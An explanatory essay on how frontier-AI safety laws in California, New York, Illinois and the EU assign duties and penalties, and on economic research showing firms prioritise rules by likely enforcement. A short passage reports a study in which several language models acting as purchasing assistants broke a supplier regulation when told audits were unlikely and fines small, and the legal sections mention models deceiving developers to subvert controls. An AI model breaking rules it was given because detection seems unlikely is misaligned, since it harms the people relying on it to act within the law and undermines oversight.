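# Which AI safety rules firms neglect when they prioritise by likelihood of enforcement

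## What AI safety laws require and who enforces them

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois adopted laws to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. The laws require developers to publish safety plans, test their models, guard them against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. Each law contains many duties, and a company can neglect one while performing the rest. Research on older areas of regulation, such as pollution control, tax and nursing homes, has found that firms short of time or money tend to focus on the rules where a breach is likely to be detected and penalised. If AI developers do the same, they may neglect duties that matter more for safety than some they perform.

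Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model in all four places. It has about a dozen duties, one compliance team, and a new model coming out on Thursday. It must publish a report on the model by the time of release, and any journalist can check that day whether it has. Its published safety plan also promises to test what could go wrong when the company's own engineers use the model. If that test slips, nobody outside the company will know for months, if ever. The regulator has a small staff and can check only some of these duties. The team has time to do only one of the two jobs properly before Thursday, and it will probably choose the report.

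Compliance is conduct that meets a legal duty. Enforcement is the work of a public authority in finding breaches and then correcting or punishing them. It depends on detection, which means that somebody with the power to act learns of the breach. Compliance triage is a firm's ranking of its legal duties by what neglecting each would cost it, so that the costliest get the most effort. The usual measure of that cost is the expected sanction, which is the probability that an authority detects and punishes a breach multiplied by the size of the penalty. In an invented example, a missing report and a skipped test both carry a fine of $1 million, but the chance of punishment is 90% for the report and 2% for the test. The expected sanctions are then $900,000 and $20,000. Such triage need not be cynical, because a team that cannot do everything has to rank its work somehow, and the likely penalty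 is the consideration that lawyers are best placed to supply.

### Whom the laws cover

The three state laws are closely related. California's was the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, then negotiated a rewrite with lawmakers that became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite replaced the original article with a text that matches long stretches of California's law word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in early July 2026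 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that some of its obligations don't apply until 2028, although the act also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws apply to "frontier models". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the Californian act in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the definition of a frontier model is based on computation rather than ability, it excludes very capable models that took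 less computation to train. The Californian legislature apparently saw this problem, since it ordered the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in the three states can use.

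A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

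The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much broader, and three of its articles matter most here. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and includes a duty to publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act, as adopted, presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic text, sound and images as artificial, and requires those who use such systems to disclose deepfakes.

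Providers of general-purpose models can use a Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. The 2026 amendments to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, include a statement that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A provider may rely on a code that the European Commission has assessed as adequate, but signing it does not settle whether the provider has obeyed the law.

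### Twelve duties

The table below lists the duties among which a developer's compliance team would have to divide its time. CA, NY and IL stand for the three state laws. "State fine" means up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. "EU fine" means up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

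| Duty | Law | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | CA, NY, IL | Public | In force in CA; from 1 January 2027 in NY and 2028 in IL; review yearly | State fine |
| Follow the framework | CA, NY, IL | Nobody directly; in IL an outside auditor | Continuous | State fine |
| Justify changes to the framework | CA, NY, IL | Public | 30 days after a material change | State fine |
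| Publish a report at each model release | CA, NY, IL | Public | Before or at release | State fine |
| Evaluate models for severe risks | CA, NY, IL through the framework; AI Act Art. 55 | Public, as a summary in the release report (states) | Summary before or at release (states) | State fine; EU fine |
| Assess risks from internal use | CA, NY, IL | Regulator, in confidence | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State fine |
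| Secure model weights | CA, NY, IL through the framework; AI Act Art. 55 | Nobody directly; the public sees a description of practices (states) | Continuous | State fine; EU fine |
| Report incidents | CA, NY, IL; AI Act Art. 55 | Regulator | 15 days in CA, 72 hours in NY and IL; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State fine; EU fine |
| Monitor after release | AI Act Art. 55 (tracking serious incidents) and Art. 72 (high-risk systems) | Regulator | For high-risk systems, once those rules apply: December 2027 or August 2028 | EU fine |
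| Protect whistleblowers | CA, IL | Employees | Standing or yearly notice of rights; monthly updates to anyone who reports internally | CA: employee lawsuit; IL: no fine listed |
| Summarise training content | AI Act Art. 53; a separate California law | Public | Before each public release (CA) | EU fine |
| Label AI output | AI Act Art. 50 | Public | Since 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | EU fine |

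A safety framework is a developer's published document saying how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Under SB 53, it must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, security for unreleased model weights (the trained numerical parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model), and risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of the ten, but a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little firmer, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects.

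The table therefore contains two kinds of legal obligation, those the law spells out and those whose details are set elsewhere. The legislature set the 30-day limit for explaining a changed framework, and an official can check compliance from the dates alone. In California, the standard for adequate model-weight security depends on what the company wrote about its own security. Article 55 of the AI Act states the security duty directly but in general terms, and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice and the Commission.

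At each release, smaller frontier developers need to report only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a model. They may also redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

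Large developers must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries are not made public and are exempt from public-records requests. They are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, while in New York the office must agree to the change.

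California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. The term covers unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The reporting deadlines differ. California gives developers 15 days from discovery of the incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Article 55 requires developers to report without undue delay but doesn't set a number of days.

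Of the duties in the table, monitoring after release is the one the three American laws cover least. None of them makes it a separate duty. The closest requirement is that a framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks, or silencing them by contract, when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass what comes through it to officers and directors every quarter. The state's fines do not cover these whistleblower duties, and employees enforce them by suing. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without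 the report. New York's act has no whistleblower section. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, copies most of California's protections but does not list breaches of them among its punishable failures. It also gives employees no right to sue under the act, so they would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

The duty to summarise training content has a counterpart in an existing California law separate from SB 53. That law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data before each public release, according to the legislature's digest of SB 53, reproduced by CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks the state's legislation.

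In addition to imposing the twelve duties, all three states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A large developer that doesn't follow its framework can therefore commit a second violation by telling the public that it does.

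### The size of the penalties

A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can incur it. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the $3 million fine for a repeat violation is 0.015%, while the EU ceiling for the same company would be $600 million. The total fine depends heavily on how many violations a court would count. SB 53 caps the fine "per violation" but does not specify whether ignoring a framework for six months is one violation or many, and the New York and Illinois acts have no formula that settles this for the safety duties.

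Frontier developers below the $500 million threshold must still report incidents, publish the short form of the release report and avoid misleading statements. But the penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company's expected penalty under them is zero, however likely detection is. Other laws may still apply, and a breach may embarrass the company, but a compliance officer who ranks duties by the size of the fine would put these duties last.

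### Who enforces them

In each state, one body receives the documents and another brings cases to court. California's developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary with the names removed. It has a narrow power to make rules under the act, which lets it designate federal incident-reporting standards that developers may follow instead of the state's.

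New York created a new office within its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. The office also keeps a register, and a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement identifying the company, its owners and its contacts. The developer must also pay a share of the office's costs. If a developer fails to file, the office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day of delay, after notice and a hearing. The Attorney General has to bring a civil action over any other violation, including a failure to follow a safety framework. The procedure is therefore quicker for a missing form than for a missing safety test, but the maximum penalty is far smaller.

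Illinois has the same kind of register, under the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and again only the Attorney General can seek the larger fines. It goes further than the other two by requiring firms to hire an independent third party each year to audit compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this duty, which begins in 2028 and carries its own state fine.

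None of the three acts authorises the office that receives the documents to enter a developer's premises or search its records. An attorney general who suspects a breach must rely on investigative powers under other laws, information from employees, or the company's own filings. In Illinois, the auditor's report will also help the attorney general investigate.

European enforcement is more centralised and, on paper, much stronger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The 2026 amendments added powers over AI systems, the finished products that people use. Where one company builds both the model and the system, such as a developer's own chatbot, the AI Office is now the only supervisor,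 with some exceptions. Its inspection powers, listed on EUR-Lex, include entering business premises in the Union, examining and copying records, questioning staff and sealing rooms. The office can also order access to a system, appoint outside experts, accept binding commitments from a company in place of a finding against it, and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that defies its orders. It must publish its decisions with the names of the parties.

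These inspection provisions apply to systems, so they cover labelling under Article 50. The evaluation and security duties in Article 55 apply to models, for which the Commission has separate powers.

### What has changed, and what may

The amendments came in a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It mainly delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems. The rules for AI in sensitive uses such as biometric identification now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the original timetable would have raised costs without justification.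 A compliance team in 2026 could reasonably give those duties lower priority.

The Omnibus did not change Articles 53 and 55. It changed Article 50 slightly, giving companies whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 four extra months to begin marking output, a period that ended on 2 December. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's note, stresses that the article's other transparency duties still applied from August, and that the Commission has issued guidelines and a voluntary code on marking to go with them.

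The American laws face a different uncertainty because federal law can preempt (override) state law, and SB 53 gives way wherever it does. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would yield to federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, notes that none of these is a statute. The three state laws therefore stand, and developers have to plan on obeying them.

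Congress could change that, but its drafts differ on how much state law to override. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a bill that would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft, reported in September, would have combined preemption with a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Obernolte–Trahan bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what the three acts contain. But Trahan's outline of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one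 would remain, and Democrats take control of the House in January. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Until that is settled, a developer deciding how much to spend on Illinois's audits, due in 2028, has to guess whether the duty will still exist by then.

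## How firms divide compliance effort among many duties

Economists usually describe a company's decision about a legal duty the way Gary Becker described crime in 1968. In his account, the offender weighs the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. This description fits regulated firms better than individual criminals, since firms keep accounts and pay lawyers to estimate risks. When a firm has a dozen duties and a limited budget, the theory predicts that a duty's value to the public makes no difference to whether the firm performs it.

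### From one duty to many

Suppose a firm cares only about money and regards a 1% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. It will perform a duty if doing so costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment for a breach multiplied by the size of the penalty. Otherwise it will take the risk. Anthony Heyes, who sets out this condition in a review of environmental enforcement, adds that compliance costs differ between firms. The same inspections and fines will therefore lead firms with low costs to comply and leave the others in breach.

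Firms can comply with most duties to varying degrees. Telle (2009), in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection*, models a factory that chooses how much pollution to clean up. Because machines fail and employees make mistakes, the factory's actual emissions are the planned amount plus a random error, and if it plans to emit exactly the legal cap, it will often exceed it. It therefore aims below the cap, spending on abatement until the last dollar reduces the expected penalty by a dollar. More frequent inspections make it aim lower still. If the factory instead controlled its emissions perfectly, and a stiff penalty began exactly at the cap, it would emit right up to the cap, and a few more inspections might change nothing.

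Now give the firm many duties and a fixed budget B, which may be money or the hours of its compliance team. It wants to

maximise Σ (pF − c) over the duties it performs, while keeping Σ c ≤ B.

In compliance triage, a firm gets the most from its budget by ranking its duties by pF/c, the expected sanction avoided per dollar spent, and working down the list until the budget runs out or the ratio drops below 1. If each duty must be performed in full or not at all, a slightly different selection will sometimes use the budget better, but the ranking is still a good guide.

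Let v be the harm that performing a duty prevents. A legislator directing the same budget would rank the duties by v/c, but the firm ranks them without regard to v. The two rankings agree only if expected sanctions rise in step with harm. When duties carry the same maximum fine, as most do in the state AI laws, expected sanctions differ only through p, so the most harmful breaches would have to be the easiest to detect. They are often the hardest, because a weak safeguard looks much like a strong one until somebody attacks it.

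### An illustrative example

The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, cover four duties that a frontier developer might have to rank. The first fine, $1 million, is about what a violation could cost in California. The second, $900 million, is 3% of a $30 billion turnover, the European maximum for a company of that size. For simplicity, the example applies each fine to all four duties, although not every law contains all of them.

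| Duty | Cost c | Chance of punishment p | pF when F = 1 | pF when F = 900 | Fine at which the duty pays (c/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 0.5 | 90% | 0.9 | 810 | 0.56 |
| Report incidents | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 270 | 3.3 |
| Assess risks from internal use | 5 | 5% | 0.05 | 45 | 100 |
| Secure model weights | 20 | 2% | 0.02 | 18 | 1,000 |

At the lower fine, only publishing the framework is worth doing. At the higher one, the developer also reports incidents and assesses internal use. It still doesn't secure the weights, because that would cost $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $18 million.

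Multiplying the fine by 900 has not changed the order of the list, because a uniform fine multiplies every duty's expected sanction by the same factor. It only changes how far down the list the developer goes. If the budget is $2 million, the developer stops after incident reporting even when the fine is $900 million, because the remaining $500,000 cannot cover a $5 million assessment of internal use. A higher fine therefore does little to reduce neglect caused by a real shortage of staff or time, unless the company responds by enlarging the budget.

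Better detection improves compliance much more when the fine is large. With a fine of $1 million, it would not be worthwhile for a firm to assess internal use or secure the weights even if the authority caught every breach, because each duty costs more than the fine. With a fine of $900 million, raising the chance of punishment for insecure weights from 2% to 2.3% would be enough to make securing them worthwhile.

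A legislature could set the fine for insecure weights at $1 billion or more, but *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) gives several reasons why penalties on companies tend to stay too low to deter. Politicians may protect firms they consider important. Limited liability and bankruptcy cap what a company can lose. Large companies can make a case too costly for a smaller agency to pursue, and responsibility within them is spread so widely that prosecutors struggle to find an individual to hold accountable.

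### When enforcing one duty weakens another

In the budget ranking, a firm neglects a duty because complying with it was never profitable. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that incentives can also take effort away from work that people were already doing. In their model of pay, an employee divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. On a flat wage, the employee still does a certain amount of work, out of interest or habit, and is happy to divide it as the employer asks because only the total effort matters to them. Once the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, every hour spent on the other task costs the employee money, so they shift effort away from it. The standard example is teachers, who may spend less time teaching children to think for themselves if they are offered a bonus for test scores. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that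 if the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do best to offer no bonus.

A fine for a visible breach works like that bonus. Suppose a developer's engineers test models for dangerous behaviour because they think it important, and a new law then imposes a well-enforced duty to document each release. If the same engineers have to write the documents, they have less time for testing. But when one task requires the other, enforcing the first also encourages the second. A team that has to publish test results, for example, must at least run some tests.

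Telle's study followed about 90 Norwegian plants in chemicals, metals, minerals and paper from 1990 to 2004. Each plant's permit limited its emissions and required internal routines, such as a system for auditing its own environmental performance. Inspectors checked both but seemed to stress the routines. They had good reason to, because emissions may lawfully vary over a day or a year, so a measurement taken during a visit reveals little, and a plant with poor routines is more likely to cause damage later.

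Telle estimated each plant's likelihood of inspection in a given year from its risk class and the result of its last inspection, then compared that threat with the plant's performance. Serious violations were significantly less common where the threat was higher, but emissions were no lower. The estimated effect of the threat on emissions was slightly positive for all four groups of pollutants examined, including greenhouse gases and acids. The violation result rests on few cases, since inspectors recorded serious violations in only 4% of the 680 observations. Some emission caps may also have been too loose to constrain any plant, in which case theory would not predict a fall in emissions. The study does not prove that work on routines took effort away from reducing emissions, but it does show an agency getting more of what its inspectors stressed without a measurable improvement in the emissions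 its permits were meant to limit.

### Does enforcement change what firms do?

Most tests of the theory come from American pollution control, where plants report their own discharges and researchers can match the reports to inspections and fines. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed this research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*. They found that inspections and penalties reduce later violations both at the plant concerned and at other plants, and that actual emissions also fall. According to *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), The Regulatory Review's summary of their article, plants responded about equally to inspections and to formal enforcement under the air and water pollution laws.

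Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports the sizes of these effects. Wesley Magat and Kip Viscusi studied 77 large pulp and paper mills in the 1980s and found that an inspection reduced discharges of one standard water pollutant by as much as 20% in the following quarter. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found the largest effect in a study of 217 mills, where one additional fine reduced the statewide rate of water violations by about two-thirds in the next year. Nearly all of that reduction came from mills that had not been fined themselves but had apparently concluded that the regulator was serious. The reduction shrank to about 27% in the second year. Formal notices of violation without a fine had very little effect.

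Larger penalties matter too, though perhaps less than the formula suggests. Sarah Stafford studied 8,411 facilities that produced hazardous waste, before and after a rule change that raised maximum fines 10- to 20-fold. Shimshack reports that the probability of a violation fell by about 15%. If firms simply compared c with pF, a tenfold rise in F would lead every firm whose compliance cost was between one and ten times the old expected sanction to comply. Either few firms were in that range or, more plausibly, many were not making the comparison very carefully.

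Stafford also found that when states spent more on environmental protection, serious hazardous-waste violations became less common but record-keeping violations increased. Firms may have moved effort from paperwork to preventing pollution, a form of triage that most people would welcome. Shimshack raises another possibility, that firms under pressure stopped reporting their own serious violations, leaving gaps in their records. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

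All this is good evidence that p and F influence firms, but much weaker evidence for the ranking, because nearly all of these studies covered one pollutant or one body of rules and not what the same firm was neglecting elsewhere. The effects also vary. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found that workplace safety inspections reduced injuries by 19% between 1979 and 1985, but by only 1% between 1992 and 1998. Dietrich Earnhart, studying wastewater plants in Kansas, showed that the same data can give different results under different statistical methods.

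### What firms know about penalties

The theory requires a firm to know p and F, or at least to estimate them reasonably well. *Certainty of Punishment* describes the offender in the standard model as having "full knowledge of the enforcement regime". In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 American firms in eight industries to check whether firms have such knowledge. For each industry they picked a "signal case", a recent and severe penalty against another firm, and asked whether the respondent had heard of it.

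Only 42% of respondents could identify the case, but 89% could recall some enforcement action against another company, and 63% had taken some environmental action after learning of one. Follow-up interviews at 35 chemical and electroplating facilities, which Shimshack also summarises, showed that managers often remembered that a firm had been in trouble but not the amount of the fine. Few had responded by fixing the fault that brought the penalty. News of a fine served more to remind managers to pay attention to environmental matters, or to reassure them that competitors who cheated would be punished.

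Part of the explanation is that most penalties get little publicity. According to the EPA's page on the research project, the press releases that attracted wide coverage generally involved a fine above $4 million or an exceptionally long prison sentence. California's AI law caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, although a fine of any size against a famous AI company would no doubt make the news.

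If managers don't know the penalties for particular breaches, they can't be ranking duties by a precise pF/c. They probably rely on a rough impression of which subjects the authorities care about. Duties that no authority has ever enforced don't contribute to that impression, and a single well-known case can move a whole subject up or down the ranking.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how the organisation handles personal data. noyb, a Vienna non-profit that brings cases against companies under the GDPR, asked such officers 65 questions about what prevents compliance and what outside pressure might improve it. In its *DPO survey*, 74% of the privacy experts said that most companies had "relevant violations". noyb describes officers caught between their legal task and the wishes of marketing departments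 and management, who have to weigh the cost of compliance against profit. Firms can thus fail to meet a legal duty even when it has a dedicated officer and carries very high maximum fines.

noyb later asked the officers where their time goes, and 510 answered in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights*. The survey also covered ways to simplify dealings in which one company processes data for another, because these often create the most paperwork, as noyb's *Evidence-Based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) explains. noyb's *GDPR Omnibus* reports that most respondents wanted to cut documentation and keep the protections, and that many asked for clearer rules because flexible ones are hard for most companies to manage. The ranking would predict heavy paperwork between businesses, since a business partner will ask for the contract before it hands over any data.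 A missing contract therefore has immediate consequences, while careless handling of data may never come to light. noyb has a stake in strict enforcement and recruited respondents through its own newsletter and social media, so they probably take privacy more seriously than the average company does.

### Why firms comply when the fines are small

The best-known objection to this approach is that firms comply more than it predicts. The EPA rarely pursues the violators it finds, and those it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of compliance. Yet firms comply much of the time. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* describes this puzzle, which is named after Winston Harrington, who proposed a solution in 1988. According to EPA totals for 2011 reported by The Regulatory Review, companies paid $168 million in fines, less than 1% of the roughly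 $19 billion they had to invest in pollution control because of enforcement.

Harrington's solution assumes that firms still minimise their costs, but over several years rather than one. The regulator divides firms into a trusted group, which it inspects rarely, and a watched group, which it inspects often and punishes harder. A firm that violates is moved to the watched group, and complying there gives it a chance of returning to the trusted group. Suppose that complying costs a watched firm 10 a year, while the expected fine for violating is 9. Over a single year, violating is cheaper. But if complying also brings a 25% chance of returning to the trusted group, where violating costs an expected 1 a year, the result changes. Violating in both of two years costs 9 + 9 = 18. Complying in the first year and violating in the second costs 10 plus an average of 7 (a 25% chance of 1 and a 75% chance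 of 9), which is 17. The firm therefore complies in the first year although the fine alone would not justify it, an effect economists call enforcement leverage.

Harrington's scheme has some support in practice. Norway's inspectors visited a plant more often after a bad report, and the plant had to pay for each inspection, typically about €15,000 for plants in the highest risk class. But when Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme in a laboratory experiment, participants responded to the incentives less sharply than the theory predicted. The scheme also needs a regulator that inspects regularly and can change how often it does so. The American state AI laws give their offices no such power, so developers don't risk being moved into a group that is inspected more often.

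*Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers another explanation, in which the agency overlooks violations in one area in return for better compliance in another. This may be sensible for a weak agency, but it also means the agency and the firm have tacitly agreed on which duties the firm may neglect.

The paradox may be smaller than it looks. Official compliance rates count only the breaches that authorities know about, and Heyes warns that true rates are likely to be lower. Averaging over all violations can also mislead. In Norway, minor breaches are common and mostly go unpunished, while serious ones are rarer and carry a credible threat of harsh punishment, which is roughly what Becker's reasoning predicts. Firms that appear to exceed their obligations may be doing so because they fear fines. Shimshack and Ward (2008) found that fines substantially reduce discharges even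 in an industry where most plants already comply, which makes sense if plants can't control their emissions exactly and want a margin of safety.

*Environmental Enforcement and Compliance (2014)*, a review covering pollution, safety and tax, concludes that deterrence works but cannot fully account for how firms behave. Shimshack gives more weight to regulation, which mattered more than any other single factor in every study he reviewed that compared it with other influences. In a survey of Canadian pulp and paper mills, 70% of managers named the government as their most important source of environmental pressure. The other 30% named something else, and when the government barely enforces a duty, such other pressures are almost all that is left to make firms comply.

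### What the other motives protect

Reputation is the motive managers mention most readily. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2005) compared regulation with other influences on pulp and paper mills in four countries. Managers in every country reported that social pressure affected how they controlled water pollution and spills. But people who live beside a paper mill can see and smell what it does. Concern for reputation encourages firms to comply with duties whose neglect outsiders can observe, and these are mostly the duties already likely to be enforced. It may even discourage incident reporting, because the report itself damages the company's reputation.

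Customers have a similar effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that sells access to its model to competing firms. These firms bear the cost when the model gives bad advice or offends someone, so they will pay more for a safer one. But the developer captures only part of the value of its safety work, so it may do too little. The incentive also covers only routine errors. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and buyers have little reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

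Liability for damages ought to fill that gap, since an injured person can sue whether or not a regulator has noticed anything. It works best when the victim can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. Victims can't recover more than the company and its insurers have, so losses beyond that amount add no deterrence. Some evidence suggests that companies respond to such limits. Don Grant and Andrew Jones compared about 2,000 chemical facilities and found higher rates of toxic release at subsidiaries, where liability rules protect the parent company.

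John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued that companies reduce pollution voluntarily to avoid stricter regulation when they expect the public to lobby for it, and found that toxic releases fell more in American states where membership of conservation groups was growing. Shimshack considers this evidence only suggestive, because the sample was small and consumer demand could explain the same pattern. If firms do have this motive, they have more reason to work on the issues that legislators and campaigners are watching. They also have a reason to free-ride, since the whole industry benefits when one firm makes a good impression.

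Professional norms, by contrast, don't depend on anyone outside the firm discovering a violation. An engineer who thinks it wrong to release an untested model will object whether or not a regulator is looking. Kagan and colleagues found that mills whose managers took a proactive attitude to the environment invested in better equipment and closer daily oversight. Such norms are the most promising protection for duties performed out of sight, but also the least dependable, because they vary with the people in charge and with how much competition they face. Earlier research had stressed social pressure and managers' commitment to obeying the law, but Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) concluded in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* that these were insufficient in trucking. According to *Building Better Compliance*, most businesses will follow the law if the worst offenders are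 punished, but the proportion is likely to vary, and disobedience might be the norm in an industry under economic stress.

A small fine can also weaken a norm. In a study of Israeli day-care centres, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents arrived late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as the price of extra childcare. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for the same effect in twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated this as a plain command, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for its Gemma 4, though five models did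 not change at all. Language models are weak evidence about how boards of directors behave. Taken with the day-care result, though, these findings are a reason to doubt that a low fine is always better than none, since a manager who had thought of a duty as an obligation may start to see a $1 million fine as the price of ignoring it.

These motives mostly reinforce the ranking of the four duties in the example. Publishing a framework, already ranked first, also pleases customers, legislators and the press. Developers put more effort into securing model weights than the expected sanction alone would justify, because the weights are their most valuable property and a rival could use a stolen copy. But a developer will protect the weights only up to the value of its own potential loss, and the harm to the public if a terrorist group obtained them could be far greater. Professional norms encourage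 incident reporting, but concern for reputation discourages it. Developers have the least incentive to assess the risks of internal use, because no customer buys the assessment, no outsider sees the work, and nobody has grounds to sue until something goes wrong. Whether a developer does this assessment properly depends largely on whether its employees insist on it.

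## How regulators choose what to enforce and what firms learn from it

A firm that ranks its duties by expected sanction has to guess how likely a regulator is to notice and punish each breach. No regulator has enough staff to check every duty of every firm, so this likelihood depends on its enforcement priorities, the rules whose breaches it investigates and punishes in practice. Over time, firms learn which rules are priorities and give the others less attention.

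### How enforcement priorities form

Suppose a regulator has 800 investigator hours (all figures are invented). Checking whether a developer published a report with its new model takes two hours, and nobody can dispute the result. Investigating whether a developer skipped a promised safety test takes 400 hours, and the regulator can prove the breach only half the time. If one release in 20 lacks its report, the regulator can check 400 releases and prove 20 breaches, or it can pursue two skipped tests and expect to prove one. A regulator that has to tell the legislature each year what it achieved will be tempted to spend its hours looking for missing reports.

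Complaints have a similar effect. The regulator doesn't have to look for them, and the people who make them expect an answer. But people complain about what has already happened to them, and a poorly secured model harms nobody until someone steals it. A scandal can temporarily reverse the pressure. Once ministers and journalists are asking why the regulator did nothing, a long and difficult case about serious harm may be the safest choice for its officials.

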